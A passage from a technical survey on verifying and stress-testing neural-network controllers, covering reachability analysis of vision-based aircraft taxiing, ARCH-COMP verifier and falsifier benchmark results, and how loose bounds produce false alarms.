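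Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes how close the aircraft will come to the edge from each starting state. Let $l(s) = 10 - |p|$ be the current distance to the edge. The value $V(s,t)$ is the smallest distance that the aircraft will reach between time $t$ and the end of the run. It is the smaller of the distance now and the value a moment later:

$$V(s,t) = \min\big(l(s),\ V(s',\, t+\Delta t)\big),$$

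where $s'$ is the state to which the controller takes the aircraft during the short time $\Delta t$. The calculation starts at the end of the run, where $V = l$, and works backwards. States with $V \le 0$ at the starting time lead to a failure. Chakraborty and Bansal solved the continuous-time version of this equation on a grid.

The state here includes the distance along the runway as well as $p$ and $\theta$, and the grid has 101 points in each dimension, or about a million in total. The method needs only one picture and one steering command per point, however many runs pass through it. The resulting map of failures is approximate and carries no guarantee, because the controller might behave differently between grid points. Chakraborty and Bansal replayed selected runs to understand them.

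They found several kinds of failure:

- Near the edges, an aircraft that points away from the centreline sees little of the runway, and the network's estimates become poor.
- The failure region is larger on the right of the centreline, because the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway from there.
- About 110 metres along the runway, the network mistakes a side marking for the centreline and steers the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch in the runway's colour, the aircraft completed its task.

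Darkness removed this last failure, because the network could no longer detect the marking. But at 190 metres, some starts near the left edge that were safe in the morning failed at night, when the centreline was too dim. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), again identified well-lit runway markings as a cause of failure.

This work also compares its method with random simulation on the same network and simulator. Computing the map took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. At the reported 6 seconds per run, that estimate implies nearly a million runs, roughly the number of grid points. However, the paper mentions about $10^5$ runs, which would take only about a week.

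If the goal is only to find a single failure, random simulation is faster. It needed 145 runs on average to hit the runway-marking failure, which takes about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run, while the map took 6.5 hours. But the map locates the whole failure region and can be used to compare morning and night, which a single failed run can't do.

The same calculation can also produce a guarantee if the analysis bounds the network's errors instead of modelling the images. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured a taxiing network's errors in $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ on test images and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. They then let an adversary choose any errors within the bounds at every moment for 20 seconds. An aircraft that started on the centreline, pointing straight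 ahead, was safe with bounds that covered 99.68% of the test errors but not with bounds that covered 99.7%.

The first result does not cover 0.32% of the errors. If a run uses 20 images whose errors are independent and distributed as in the test set, about 6% of runs will contain at least one error outside the bounds. These runs won't necessarily fail, but the guarantee does not apply to them. Lin and colleagues also found other settings of the steering rule that remained safe at 99.7%, so changing the steering rule is a possible repair, as well as changing the network.

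### Failures of Boeing's network in ordinary conditions

The main requirement for Boeing's system is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, which is much stricter than the 10-metre limit. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* using VerifAI, a toolkit that draws test conditions from a description written by the user, runs a simulator and scores each run by its robustness. Because many tests started away from the centreline, they gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

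The Berkeley team varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position, but added no pixel noise. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway entirely in 9.1% of runs. The team obtained these figures from a copy of the network that it trained with Boeing's settings, after getting qualitatively similar results on the version that Boeing supplied.

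Failures were so common that Fremont and colleagues found them easily and spent most of their effort explaining them. They plotted the robustness score against each condition. The network did badly in the dim early morning. It also did badly where another runway crossed the test runway, because the crossing hid the painted lines. Its performance fluctuated on clear afternoons too. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the picture after noon. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, and the fluctuations disappeared. By contrast, an evening shadow had little effect on the other taxiing network in the follow-up to Chakraborty and Bansal's study.

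They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and reran the failures they had found. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the steering rule was not to blame. Retraining the network helped considerably:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
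| Evenly spread sample of the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the start of the runway and near the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better near the crossing but worse than the two before it on the rest of the runway. Adding images of known failures could even lower the success rate. When Fremont and colleagues continued training the version that had succeeded 82% of the time with more images of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%.

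A network of this size is too large for the generator method as Katz and colleagues applied it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, instead replaced the camera and Boeing's network with a table of error frequencies. They divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. For each true state $s$, they counted how often the network reported each state $y$ on a set of labelled pictures:

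$$\alpha(s)(y) = \frac{C(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s,y')}.$$

Combining these probabilities with simple models of the steering and the motion gives a Markov chain, a system in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. A program can then calculate the probability of an error, defined here as the aircraft being more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

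Watson and colleagues built separate tables for bright and dark pictures. The network identified the correct heading range in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. In dark pictures of an aircraft near the centreline and pointing roughly straight, it output a heading well to one side more often (621 times) than the correct state (499 times).

They then calculated the worst-case error probability over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that starts in the central, straight-ahead state with a probability of at least 90%. It was 3.0% if both periods were bright and 55.1% if both were dark. With a single table for all pictures, as in earlier work, it was 30.7%, well above the result for bright periods and well below the one for dark periods.

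The method can also bound the error probability for a sequence of bright and dark periods in any order. For suitable starting conditions, the probability of an error within $k$ periods is at most

$$1 - (1 - 0.306)^k.$$

This is 31% for one period and 52% for two, and it approaches 100% as $k$ grows. Watson and colleagues advise readers not to take the exact probabilities too seriously, because the model is coarse. Each position range is 3.2 metres wide, so the model can't represent Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement exactly. The model also assumes that, within one lighting condition, the chance of a wrong estimate depends only on the current state. But the shadows and the runway crossing that Fremont and colleagues identified can cause wrong estimates in many consecutive pictures, and such a run may be much more dangerous than the same number of errors spread at random.

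## Benchmarks on which both kinds of tool run

The ARCH competition has one category for verifiers of neural control systems and another for failure-search tools. In the verifiers' category, different programs analyse the same networks with the same plant equations, starting sets and properties, so most comparisons are matched. Sasaki and colleagues report that the four entrants in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The organisers ran all four on the same twelve benchmarks as in 2025, using one server with a 64-core processor. Some benchmarks have several controllers or settings, and each combination counts as one instance.

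### Verifiers that search first

CORA begins by simulating random runs. If one breaks the property, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds to confirm the failure. It attempts a proof only if no run fails. CROWN-Reach includes a falsifier that samples starting states. JuliaReach's developers choose a starting point themselves, often a corner of the starting box, and the tool computes a narrow set around the run from that point.

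The search is fast. Manzanas Lopez (2022) lists the time CORA spent on each stage in an earlier edition. Simulation took 0.9 of 2.6 seconds for a cruise controller and 0.4 of 11.4 seconds for a cart with a rotating weight. If the search finds a failure, the tool doesn't need to attempt a proof.

The failures in this contest are also easy to find. In 2026, both the airplane benchmark and one of the double-pendulum controllers failed when every uncertain starting variable had its highest permitted value. The airplane failed within seven control periods. These benchmarks therefore can't show how well the tools would handle failures as rare as those Bak and Tran found in ACAS Xu.

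### Verdicts on the same instances

CORA attempted 23 instances. It verified 14, falsified 7 and left 2 unresolved.

| Verdict | Instances, with CORA's time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Verified | Cruise control 3.2; cart with rotating weight 2.4, 4.7 and 9.0; unicycle 8.0; single pendulum 4.1; attitude control 5.2; quadrotor 33.4; navigation 2.3 and 411.6; CartPole 227.2 (smaller starting set); three VerticalCAS settings, 0.1 to 0.2 each |
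| Falsified | Airplane 6.8; "more robust" double pendulum 5.6; five VerticalCAS settings, under 0.1 each |
| Unresolved | "Less robust" double pendulum 5.6; docking 95.0 |

The names of the double-pendulum controllers are misleading. The "more robust" controller violates its safety property and the "less robust" one satisfies its own, but the first property is stricter. It requires all angles and angular speeds to stay between −1.5 and 1.5, while the second allows −1.7 to 2.

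CROWN-Reach verified 14 instances, falsified 7 and left 1 unresolved. JuliaReach verified 11, falsified 4 and left 2 unresolved. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradicted each other, and all three reached a definite verdict on 14 instances. They are separate programs that represent sets differently, so their agreement is some protection against software errors. The table lists the instances on which at least one of them had difficulty.

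| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Less robust" double pendulum | Unresolved | Verified, 67 s | Verified, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Unresolved |
| Navigation, standard policy | Verified, 412 s | Verified, 135 s | Not verified |
| CartPole | Verified on a smaller set, 227 s | Unresolved | No result |
| Docking | Unresolved | No result | Unresolved |

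No tool is best on all of these benchmarks. On the quadrotor, CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. On the standard navigation policy, CROWN-Reach was about three times faster than CORA.

Verdicts have barely changed since 2025, but some have become faster to obtain. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote part of the code. The progress is larger over a longer period. POLAR, a verification tool from 2021, took 1,271 seconds on a quadrotor with the same number of state variables, and *POLAR* (2021) reports that a rival tool needed more than five hours for the first 3 of 50 control steps.

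The tools record partial proofs differently. In CartPole, a controller balancing a pole on a moving cart must bring both almost to rest within 8 seconds and hold them there for another 2. CORA proved this after shrinking the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its width, which leaves $0.4^4$, or 2.6%, of the original starting set. CORA's results still list the instance as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach proved docking safe for a quarter of its starting set, but its results list that instance as unresolved.

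Benchmarks have also changed while keeping the same name. JuliaReach falsified the single pendulum benchmark in 2022 and verified it in 2026. The two verdicts don't conflict, because the organisers had lowered the largest starting angle from 1.2 to 1.175 radians in between.

### The attitude-control property

In the attitude-control benchmark, a network sets three torques on a rotating body every 0.1 seconds. The body must stay out of a small box of unsafe states for 3 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took 3 to 7 seconds to prove that this specification holds, although Sasaki and colleagues say the aim is to show that it does not.

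The added sentence is probably an old wording error. If the property failed, three separate verifiers would have to be wrong. Almost the same sentence appears in the 2022 report, with the same starting set and unsafe set, and JuliaReach verified the property then too. JuliaReach's documentation page, *Attitude Control*, gives the property as never reaching the unsafe states within 3 time units. Perhaps the sentence originally meant that reaching the unsafe set was the claim to disprove.

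The results table for the fourth tool, immrax, lists attitude control as falsified, but the accompanying text reports a successful proof. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had already named attitude control as one of two benchmarks on which immrax's result differed from the others, which suggests that the table is right. However, the 2026 report shows no failing run for this benchmark, although it shows one for the single pendulum. Even a real failure would not contradict the other tools' proofs, because here, as in the single-pendulum case described earlier, immrax doesn't hold the command constant between samples.

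### VerticalCAS and the pilot's response

VerticalCAS is related to HorizontalCAS but issues advisories to climb or descend rather than turn. It has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Once a second, the network for the previous advisory computes a new one from three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

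In the benchmark, the ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is already descending. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds. An advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. If the system advises against descending, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is 32.2 feet per second squared.

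The official property covers every choice the pilot could make. Some tools can't handle all of them efficiently, so the organisers allow two simpler versions, one where the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and another where the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

A short calculation shows why the choice matters. Suppose that the system advises against descending from the first second, and that the pilot responds with a constant upward acceleration $a$. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at $v$ feet per second, its height above the intruder after $k$ seconds is

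$$129 - vk + \tfrac{1}{2}ak^2,$$

until the descent stops. For $v = 22.5$, the middle acceleration gives a smallest height of 102.8 feet, after two seconds. The weakest acceleration gives 97.7 feet, after three seconds. The table shows the same calculation for all four starting speeds, with the contest verdicts.

| Starting climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
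| −19.5 | 108.8 ft, verified | 106.1 ft, verified |
| −22.5 | 102.8 ft, verified | 97.7 ft, falsified |
| −25.5 | 94.8 ft, falsified | 88.7 ft, falsified |
| −28.5 | 85.8 ft, falsified | 79.4 ft, falsified |

This simple calculation gives the same eight verdicts that CORA and CROWN-Reach both reached. At −22.5, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another. The official property allows both pilots, so the controller violates it. The proof for the middle acceleration covers only a special case.

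A proof for the worst acceleration may not cover every pilot either. With up to three options each second, there can be as many as $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences in ten seconds, and the proofs at −19.5 cover only two rules for choosing among the options. The choice that brings the aircraft closest in the next second isn't necessarily the most dangerous overall, because it may also prompt the system to issue a stronger advisory sooner.

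JuliaReach was used only on the middle-acceleration version, so its results don't include the failure at −22.5. In 2022 it was used to run ten simulations with the same rule instead of computing a proof. The two slower descents appeared safe and the two faster ones unsafe, which the later analysis confirmed. Like the proof, the simulations did not cover weaker pilot responses.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

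In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 0.002054 \times \text{distance},$$

in metres and metres per second. The policy has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Simulations from CORA and JuliaReach suggest that it obeys the limit for the required 40 seconds, but neither tool could prove this for the full starting set. CORA's computed set grew explosively, a problem of loose bounds and not evidence of a real failure. Sasaki and colleagues don't report how many simulations the tools ran, so the clean runs don't yield a bound on the failure probability.

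They attribute the difficulty to the non-linear speed limit. That can't be the only cause, because CORA's reachable set grows explosively whatever property it is checked against. The starting set is also almost touching the unsafe set. At its nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second, while the starting speed can be as high as 0.396, so even slightly loose bounds would overlap the unsafe set.

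JuliaReach proved safety after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198. In 2022, it could prove safety for only about four millionths of the starting set.

In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. The benchmark compares two policies, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained one with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the network from individual states, and the other on sets of nearby states.

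| Tool | Standard policy | Set-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | 32.6 s |

CORA needed about 180 times as long to verify the standard policy as the other, and CROWN-Reach needed 6 times as long. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard policy and 25 for the other. Both policies are safe, so a failure search over this starting set would find nothing wrong with either, and they differ only in how easily a verifier can prove them safe. The comparison involves one network of each kind, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain if the developers retrained both.

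### Neural controllers in the search contest

The failure-search category uses executable models, mostly in the simulation program Simulink, and each tool searches for an input signal that violates a requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes a suite that includes two systems with neural controllers. The contest still used both systems in 2026.

In the first, a network keeps a magnet floating at a reference position, which the search can change during the run. The permitted error is

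$$e = 0.005 + \beta\,|\mathrm{Ref}|,$$

where $\mathrm{Ref}$ is the reference position, between 1 and 3. Whenever the magnet is further off than this, it must return within 2 seconds and then stay within the permitted error for a full second. The standard requirement has $\beta = 0.03$, and a more lenient one has $\beta = 0.04$. The table gives the 2026 results from Khandait and colleagues for an input with three constant segments. Each entry is the number of trials out of ten that found a violation, with the average number of simulations in the successful trials.

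| Method | $\beta = 0.03$ | $\beta = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 10 (277) | 4 (358) |
| ARIsTEO | 10 (129) | 1 (305) |
| ATheNA | 10 (53) | No result |
| ForeSee | 10 (127) | 5 (809) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (158) | 10 (170) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (76) | 0 |

The controller violates both requirements. Guidance helped on the standard requirement, but two of the guided tools did worse than random sampling on the lenient one. The comparison is not entirely even, because ATheNA's developers studied the model and wrote a hint for the search by hand, while Ψ-TaLiRo had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the magnet.

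The best results on this benchmark date from 2021, when the tool zlscheck found a violation of the standard requirement in all 50 trials, after 1.3 simulations on average. Its developers had rewritten the model in another language so that the tool could calculate gradients. They replayed each failure on the original Simulink model and discarded those that did not recur. The tool did not take part in 2026.

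In 2021, the organisers also began to replay the failures that tools reported. To allow for numerical differences, they accepted a run as a failure even if its robustness was slightly positive, up to 0.1 for the magnet. Ernst and colleagues call this tolerance somewhat loose. Under the usual definition of robustness, no run can score above the largest permitted error, which is 0.095 for the standard requirement. The check would therefore have accepted any reported run, even one with perfect control.

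Replaying these failures was still difficult years later. In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the checking program rejected several magnet failures found by ARIsTEO and ATheNA, although manual inspection confirmed them. The researchers didn't have time to find the cause.

The second system is the steam condenser mentioned earlier. When the search can shape the input freely, some tools reliably find failures. In 2021, three tools each found one in at least 48 of 50 trials, and zlscheck needed only about two simulations. In 2025, FReaK found one in all ten trials, after about 45 simulations on average. No tool found a failure in 2026, but FReaK did not enter that year, so the drop reflects a change in participants rather than a safer controller.

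No tool reported a failure on the condenser benchmark in 2021, 2025 or 2026 when inputs had a fixed format of 20 constant segments, and nobody has shown whether one exists. For this format, Part-X gave a 95% upper bound of 0.000027 on the share of inputs that cause a failure, but it gave a bound of zero for free inputs, for which failures are known. A proof could settle the question, but the verifiers' contest covers only feedforward networks, and the condenser's controller is recurrent, meaning it keeps an internal memory between steps.

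The organisers added five synthetic benchmarks in 2025. These are recurrent networks trained to imitate a whole system, so they don't contain a separate controller. No tool found a failure of the second synthetic benchmark in either year.

### What a common scoreboard would need

The two contests belong to the same workshop, but they have no system in common.

| | Verifiers' contest | Search contest |
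|---|---|---|
| System | Equations and a separate network file | Executable model, usually in Simulink |
| What varies | Mostly the starting state | Mostly an input signal over time |
| Property | Avoid or reach a set of states | Temporal-logic formula, often with several deadlines |
| Computers | One shared server | Each team's own |
| Result | Verdict and time | Success rate and number of simulations |

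The benchmarks also have different purposes. Several of the verifiers' benchmarks are safe but hard to prove safe. The search contest's organisers set the limits of some requirements so that a violation exists but is reasonably hard to find. Few benchmarks therefore test verifiers on well-hidden failures or search tools on systems known to be safe.

It would be easier to run the search tools on the verifiers' benchmarks than the reverse. A search tool needs only to simulate the equations and vary the starting state, and most of the properties are simple to write in temporal logic. Khandait and colleagues plan to accept models written in Python, which would remove one obstacle. Docking would be a good first test, because one failing run from anywhere in its full starting set would settle an instance that no verifier has resolved. Running the verifiers on the search tools' benchmarks would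 require translating each Simulink model into equations, as zlscheck's developers did by hand.

Both kinds of tool would also need the same exact description of each problem. Sasaki and colleagues note that the specifications currently come in a plain text file, and they propose a standard format that would state the starting set, the property, the control period and how the controller connects to the plant. A file in that format would settle the purpose of the attitude-control benchmark and whether a command is held between samples. For VerticalCAS, it would also have to state which accelerations the pilot may choose.

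Tools tested on benchmarks with the same name may have run on different networks. To test FABRIC, Akinwande and colleagues trained new controllers with 0.5, 1 or 2 times as many neurons as the contest's networks. Their 4,182 seconds for attitude control can't be compared with CROWN-Reach's 3.2 seconds, because the weights differ.

A shared results table would have to give the proportion of the starting set that a tool proved safe, so that a proof for 2.6% of the set doesn't count as a proof for the whole set. It would also have to give the number of simulations a tool ran before it found the first failure, including those that a verifier runs before it attempts a proof.

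Each reported failure would need to include its starting state and inputs at full precision. In 2026, the search contest's checking program rejected some valid runs of a fuel-control model because the tool that exported them had rounded a throttle angle just below the limit of 61.2 degrees to exactly 61.2.

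## False alarms from loose bounds

CORA's computed set for the docking benchmark grew explosively, although the simulated runs stayed within the speed limit. Cai and colleagues trace such growth to two kinds of error. *One-step error* arises within a control period, mainly because the analysis does not keep track of which action belongs to which state. *Multi-step error* arises between periods, when the analysis replaces the computed set with a simpler shape, such as a box or a list of grid cells, and continues from that shape.

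### A two-step example

Take the earlier system in which each action halves the state:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5\,x_t.$$

If it starts somewhere between 1 and 2, the true sets are [0.5, 1] and then [0.25, 0.5].

An analysis that treats $x$ and $u$ as independent adds their ranges. At the first step, $u$ lies between −1 and −0.5, and the sum is [0, 1.5]. At the second step, $u$ lies between −0.75 and 0, and the sum is [−0.75, 1.5]. If states below −0.5 are unsafe, the analysis raises a false alarm at this step. The value −0.75 comes from pairing the state 0 with the action −0.75, which the controller outputs only in the state 1.5.

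Now suppose the analysis keeps the link between $x$ and $u$ but rounds each set outwards to whole numbers, as a coarse grid would. This removes the one-step error and leaves only multi-step error.

| Step | True set | $x$ and $u$ independent | Link kept, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
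| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] | [0, 1] |

The rounded set never goes below 0, so the earlier false alarm disappears. But the set also stops shrinking after step one, so this analysis would raise a new false alarm if states above 0.9 were unsafe from step two onwards.

### Both errors in the taxiing analysis

Cai and colleagues measured the two errors separately on the taxiing model of Katz and colleagues. The baseline method calculates the largest possible next heading by combining the largest heading in a cell with the largest steering angle, even if the two never occur together.

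The one-step method carries star sets through the network and the equations of motion, so each steering angle stays linked to the states that produce it. It still rounds the result to grid cells after every control period. The two-step method chains two periods and rounds only after the second.

| Method | Cells reached from one cell after 2 s | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
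| Baseline | 55 | 661 | Not reported |
| One-step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Two-step | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

Keeping the link between state and action removed 278 cells from the final set. Rounding half as often removed another 143 but took 77 times as much computing time. Cai and colleagues had first tried the simpler approach of adding the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer. This failed because the verifier's initial, loose bound on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations is infinite.

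On the original problem, all three methods prove that the aircraft converges to the centre. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the baseline and one-step methods could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the two-step method could. With a controller that had less training and converged more slowly, only the baseline failed. These failures were certainly false alarms, because another method proved the same model safe from the same starting states.

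### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also studied a car that has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. A generator again replaces the camera, and the state consists of the distance to the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and the speed, up to 30 metres per second. They divided these ranges into 10,000 cells, ran 5,000 simulations from each cell, and found collisions in 3,463 cells.

With the controller acting 20 times a second, one-step analysis proved none of the other 6,537 cells safe, not even those with a nearly stationary car at the far end of the range. Two-step analysis proved 384 safe, and three-step analysis proved 2,669 safe, leaving 3,868 unresolved.

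One-step analysis failed completely because of the size of the cells, each of which covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. Drag alone slows the car by 2.53 m/s², according to the constants Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, so a car in the slowest row of cells would stop within 3 centimetres even without braking. But bringing every speed in that row to zero within one 0.05-second step takes a deceleration of 6 m/s², which requires hard braking. If the car brakes less, part of the computed set stays in the slowest row, and a sliver of it crosses into the next cell towards the obstacle. The analysis rounds this sliver up to the whole cell, including the edge nearest the obstacle and the highest speed, and repeats the step. A car that can move at most 1.5 centimetres per step therefore seems to advance 60 centimetres each time and hit the obstacle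 after about 100 steps.

Over three steps, drag alone reduces the speed by 0.38 metres per second, more than the height of a row. The computed set therefore always moves down at least one row before the analysis rounds it.

Cai and colleagues then slowed the controller to 10 and 5 decisions per second. The table sorts their results by the time between roundings.

| Time between roundings | Controller rate and method | Cells proved safe |
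|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, one-step | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz, two-step | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz, one-step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, three-step | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz, two-step | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz, one-step | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz, three-step | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz, two-step | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz, three-step | 6,035 |

An appendix to the paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 Hz, but the percentages in its main text match the order given here.

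The number of cells proved safe depends almost entirely on the time between roundings, and hardly at all on whether that time contains one decision or two. The network also matters little. Three-step analysis proved 5,707 cells safe for a much larger controller with transformer layers, tested at 10 Hz, compared with 5,739 for the smaller one. Analyzing the larger controller took about ten times as long.

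Slowing the controller from 20 Hz to 5 Hz made the car slightly less safe. Simulations found collisions in 3,617 cells, 4.4% more than at 20 Hz. But the share of all cells left unresolved fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, so an engineer who compared only the proved cells would choose the less safe controller.

### Unresolved cells and false alarms

An unresolved cell is a false alarm only if every run from it is safe. Simulation can't establish this, because 5,000 runs without a failure only put an upper bound of 0.06% on the share of runs from that cell that fail.

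Simulation can still limit the share of false alarms. Suppose that an analysis fails to prove $N$ regions safe, and that simulation finds a real failure in $F$ of them. Those $F$ alarms are correct, so at most $N - F$ are false. If a tighter method later proves $S$ of the regions safe, at least $S$ were false:

$$\frac{S}{N} \;\le\; \text{false-alarm share} \;\le\; \frac{N-F}{N}.$$

For the 20 Hz braking controller, three-step analysis left 7,331 cells without a proof, and 3,463 of them contained a simulated collision. At most 3,868 of these alarms, or 53%, were therefore false. For the 5 Hz controller, the same calculation gives at most 348 false alarms out of 3,965, or 9%.

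When testing CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues proved 1,105 of the 20 Hz controller's 3,868 unresolved cells safe without analysing the network. For example, drag alone stops a car travelling at 10 metres per second within about 20 metres, so a car that starts farther away is safe whatever the controller does. At least 15% of the controller's alarms were therefore false. Akinwande and colleagues later used another procedure to prove all but one of the 3,868 cells safe, so the true share of false alarms was almost exactly the upper limit.

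The upper limit is less accurate when failures are rare, because simulation then misses real failures, which makes correct alarms look false. It also depends on region size. An alarm is correct if its region contains even one failing run, which is more likely in a large region. If an analysis treated the whole starting set as one region, every alarm about an unsafe controller would count as correct, however loose the bounds. False-alarm shares from different grids are therefore hard to compare.

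### A test in which nearly all alarms were real

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) measured the share of false alarms for a continuous-action version of the mountain car, which has to reach the top of the hill within 200 steps. The policies are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing the state variables with fixed thresholds, so the result does not cover neural networks.

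For each of six policies, the range of starting positions was divided into 1,024 strips, and 1,024 simulations were run from every strip. For 2,737 strips, the verifier raised an alarm because it could not prove that the car would always reach the top in time. In 2,698 of those strips (98.6%), at least one simulated car failed to do so, which means at most 39 alarms (1.4%) were false.

Several features of this task keep the bounds tight. The state has only two variables, and every car starts at rest in a very narrow strip. The verifier represents the reachable states as zonotopes, which preserve the link between position and speed. A decision tree applies one fixed action in each region between its thresholds, so the verifier does not have to bound a network's output. It only has to split the reachable set along the thresholds, although this introduces some error because a piece of a zonotope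 is usually not a zonotope.

CartPole gave a different result. König and colleagues used boxes for its four state variables. They sampled 18,581 boxes and compared the verifier's next box with the smallest box containing all the true next states. The median excess was at most 0.02% of the width in any dimension. If every step added that much and there were no other source of error, a box would be only 4% too wide after 200 steps.

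This measurement leaves out the multi-step error because it compares one box with another. The true states may fill only part of even the smallest box, and the verifier carries the empty corners forward. Thresholds make the problem worse. If a box extends slightly past a threshold, the verifier splits off a thin piece and applies a different action to it, such as a push to the left instead of the right. The piece may then move far from every state the cart can reach.

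To test the combined effect, König and colleagues took the part of the starting set that led to the first alarm, cut it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the alarm had occurred. No real run in those cases could have failed at that step, so at least 16 of the 21 first alarms were false.

A policy can be unsafe even if the first alarm about it is false, because a real failure may occur later. König and colleagues also tried to verify 21 CartPole trees that they had extracted from a neural network using VIPER, an existing method. None passed verification for 200 steps, and simulation found real failures in 20 of them. One of these 20 failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a tester who ran 5,000 simulations of it would have had about a 0.06% chance of seeing a failure and might have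 dismissed a correct verdict as a false alarm.

### When looseness dominates

Short control periods are a problem for grid methods even when the controller is good. A simple model shows why. Suppose that the controller multiplies the width $w$ of the reachable set by a factor $c$ at each step, and that rounding then adds $e$:

$$w_{t+1} = c\,w_t + e.$$

If $c$ is less than 1, the width settles at $e/(1-c)$. Otherwise it grows without limit. For example, if a controller halves the width every second and rounding adds one cell per step, the width settles at 2 cells when the controller makes one decision per second. At ten decisions per second, the controller has less time to correct between roundings, so $c$ rises to 0.93 and the width settles at 15 cells. At a hundred per second it settles at 145 cells, which is wider than the 128-cell taxiing grid.

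In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) observed this effect on the taxiing model. They kept the controller and the grid the same and changed only how often the controller acts.

| Decisions per second | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

More frequent steering usually improves control, so the fall to zero almost certainly comes from the analysis and not from the aircraft.

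The model also suggests that a controller that corrects errors slowly is harder to verify, even if it is safe. This is consistent with the baseline method's failure on the less-trained taxiing controller.

The errors accumulate over more steps when the horizon is long. Lin and colleagues compared their Hamilton-Jacobi method with NNV, which they ran by enclosing the set in a new box at each step. NNV's backward sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as conservative, and the gap widened with the number of steps. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation avoids this growth because it updates values on a fixed grid instead of enclosing a moving set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that errors often compounded in the same way in early tools that passed bounds back and forth between a network and a plant model.

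Boxes also fit worse as the number of state variables grows. If the true set is a ball, 21% of the smallest box around it is empty in two dimensions. The empty share rises to 92% in six dimensions and 99.97% in twelve, the number of state variables of a quadrotor. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) reports a related problem with Taylor models. A verifier can occasionally replace the accumulated error terms with a box and start afresh, which helps in low dimensions but adds large errors in high ones. The paper proposes doing this separately for the controller's variables and the physical ones.

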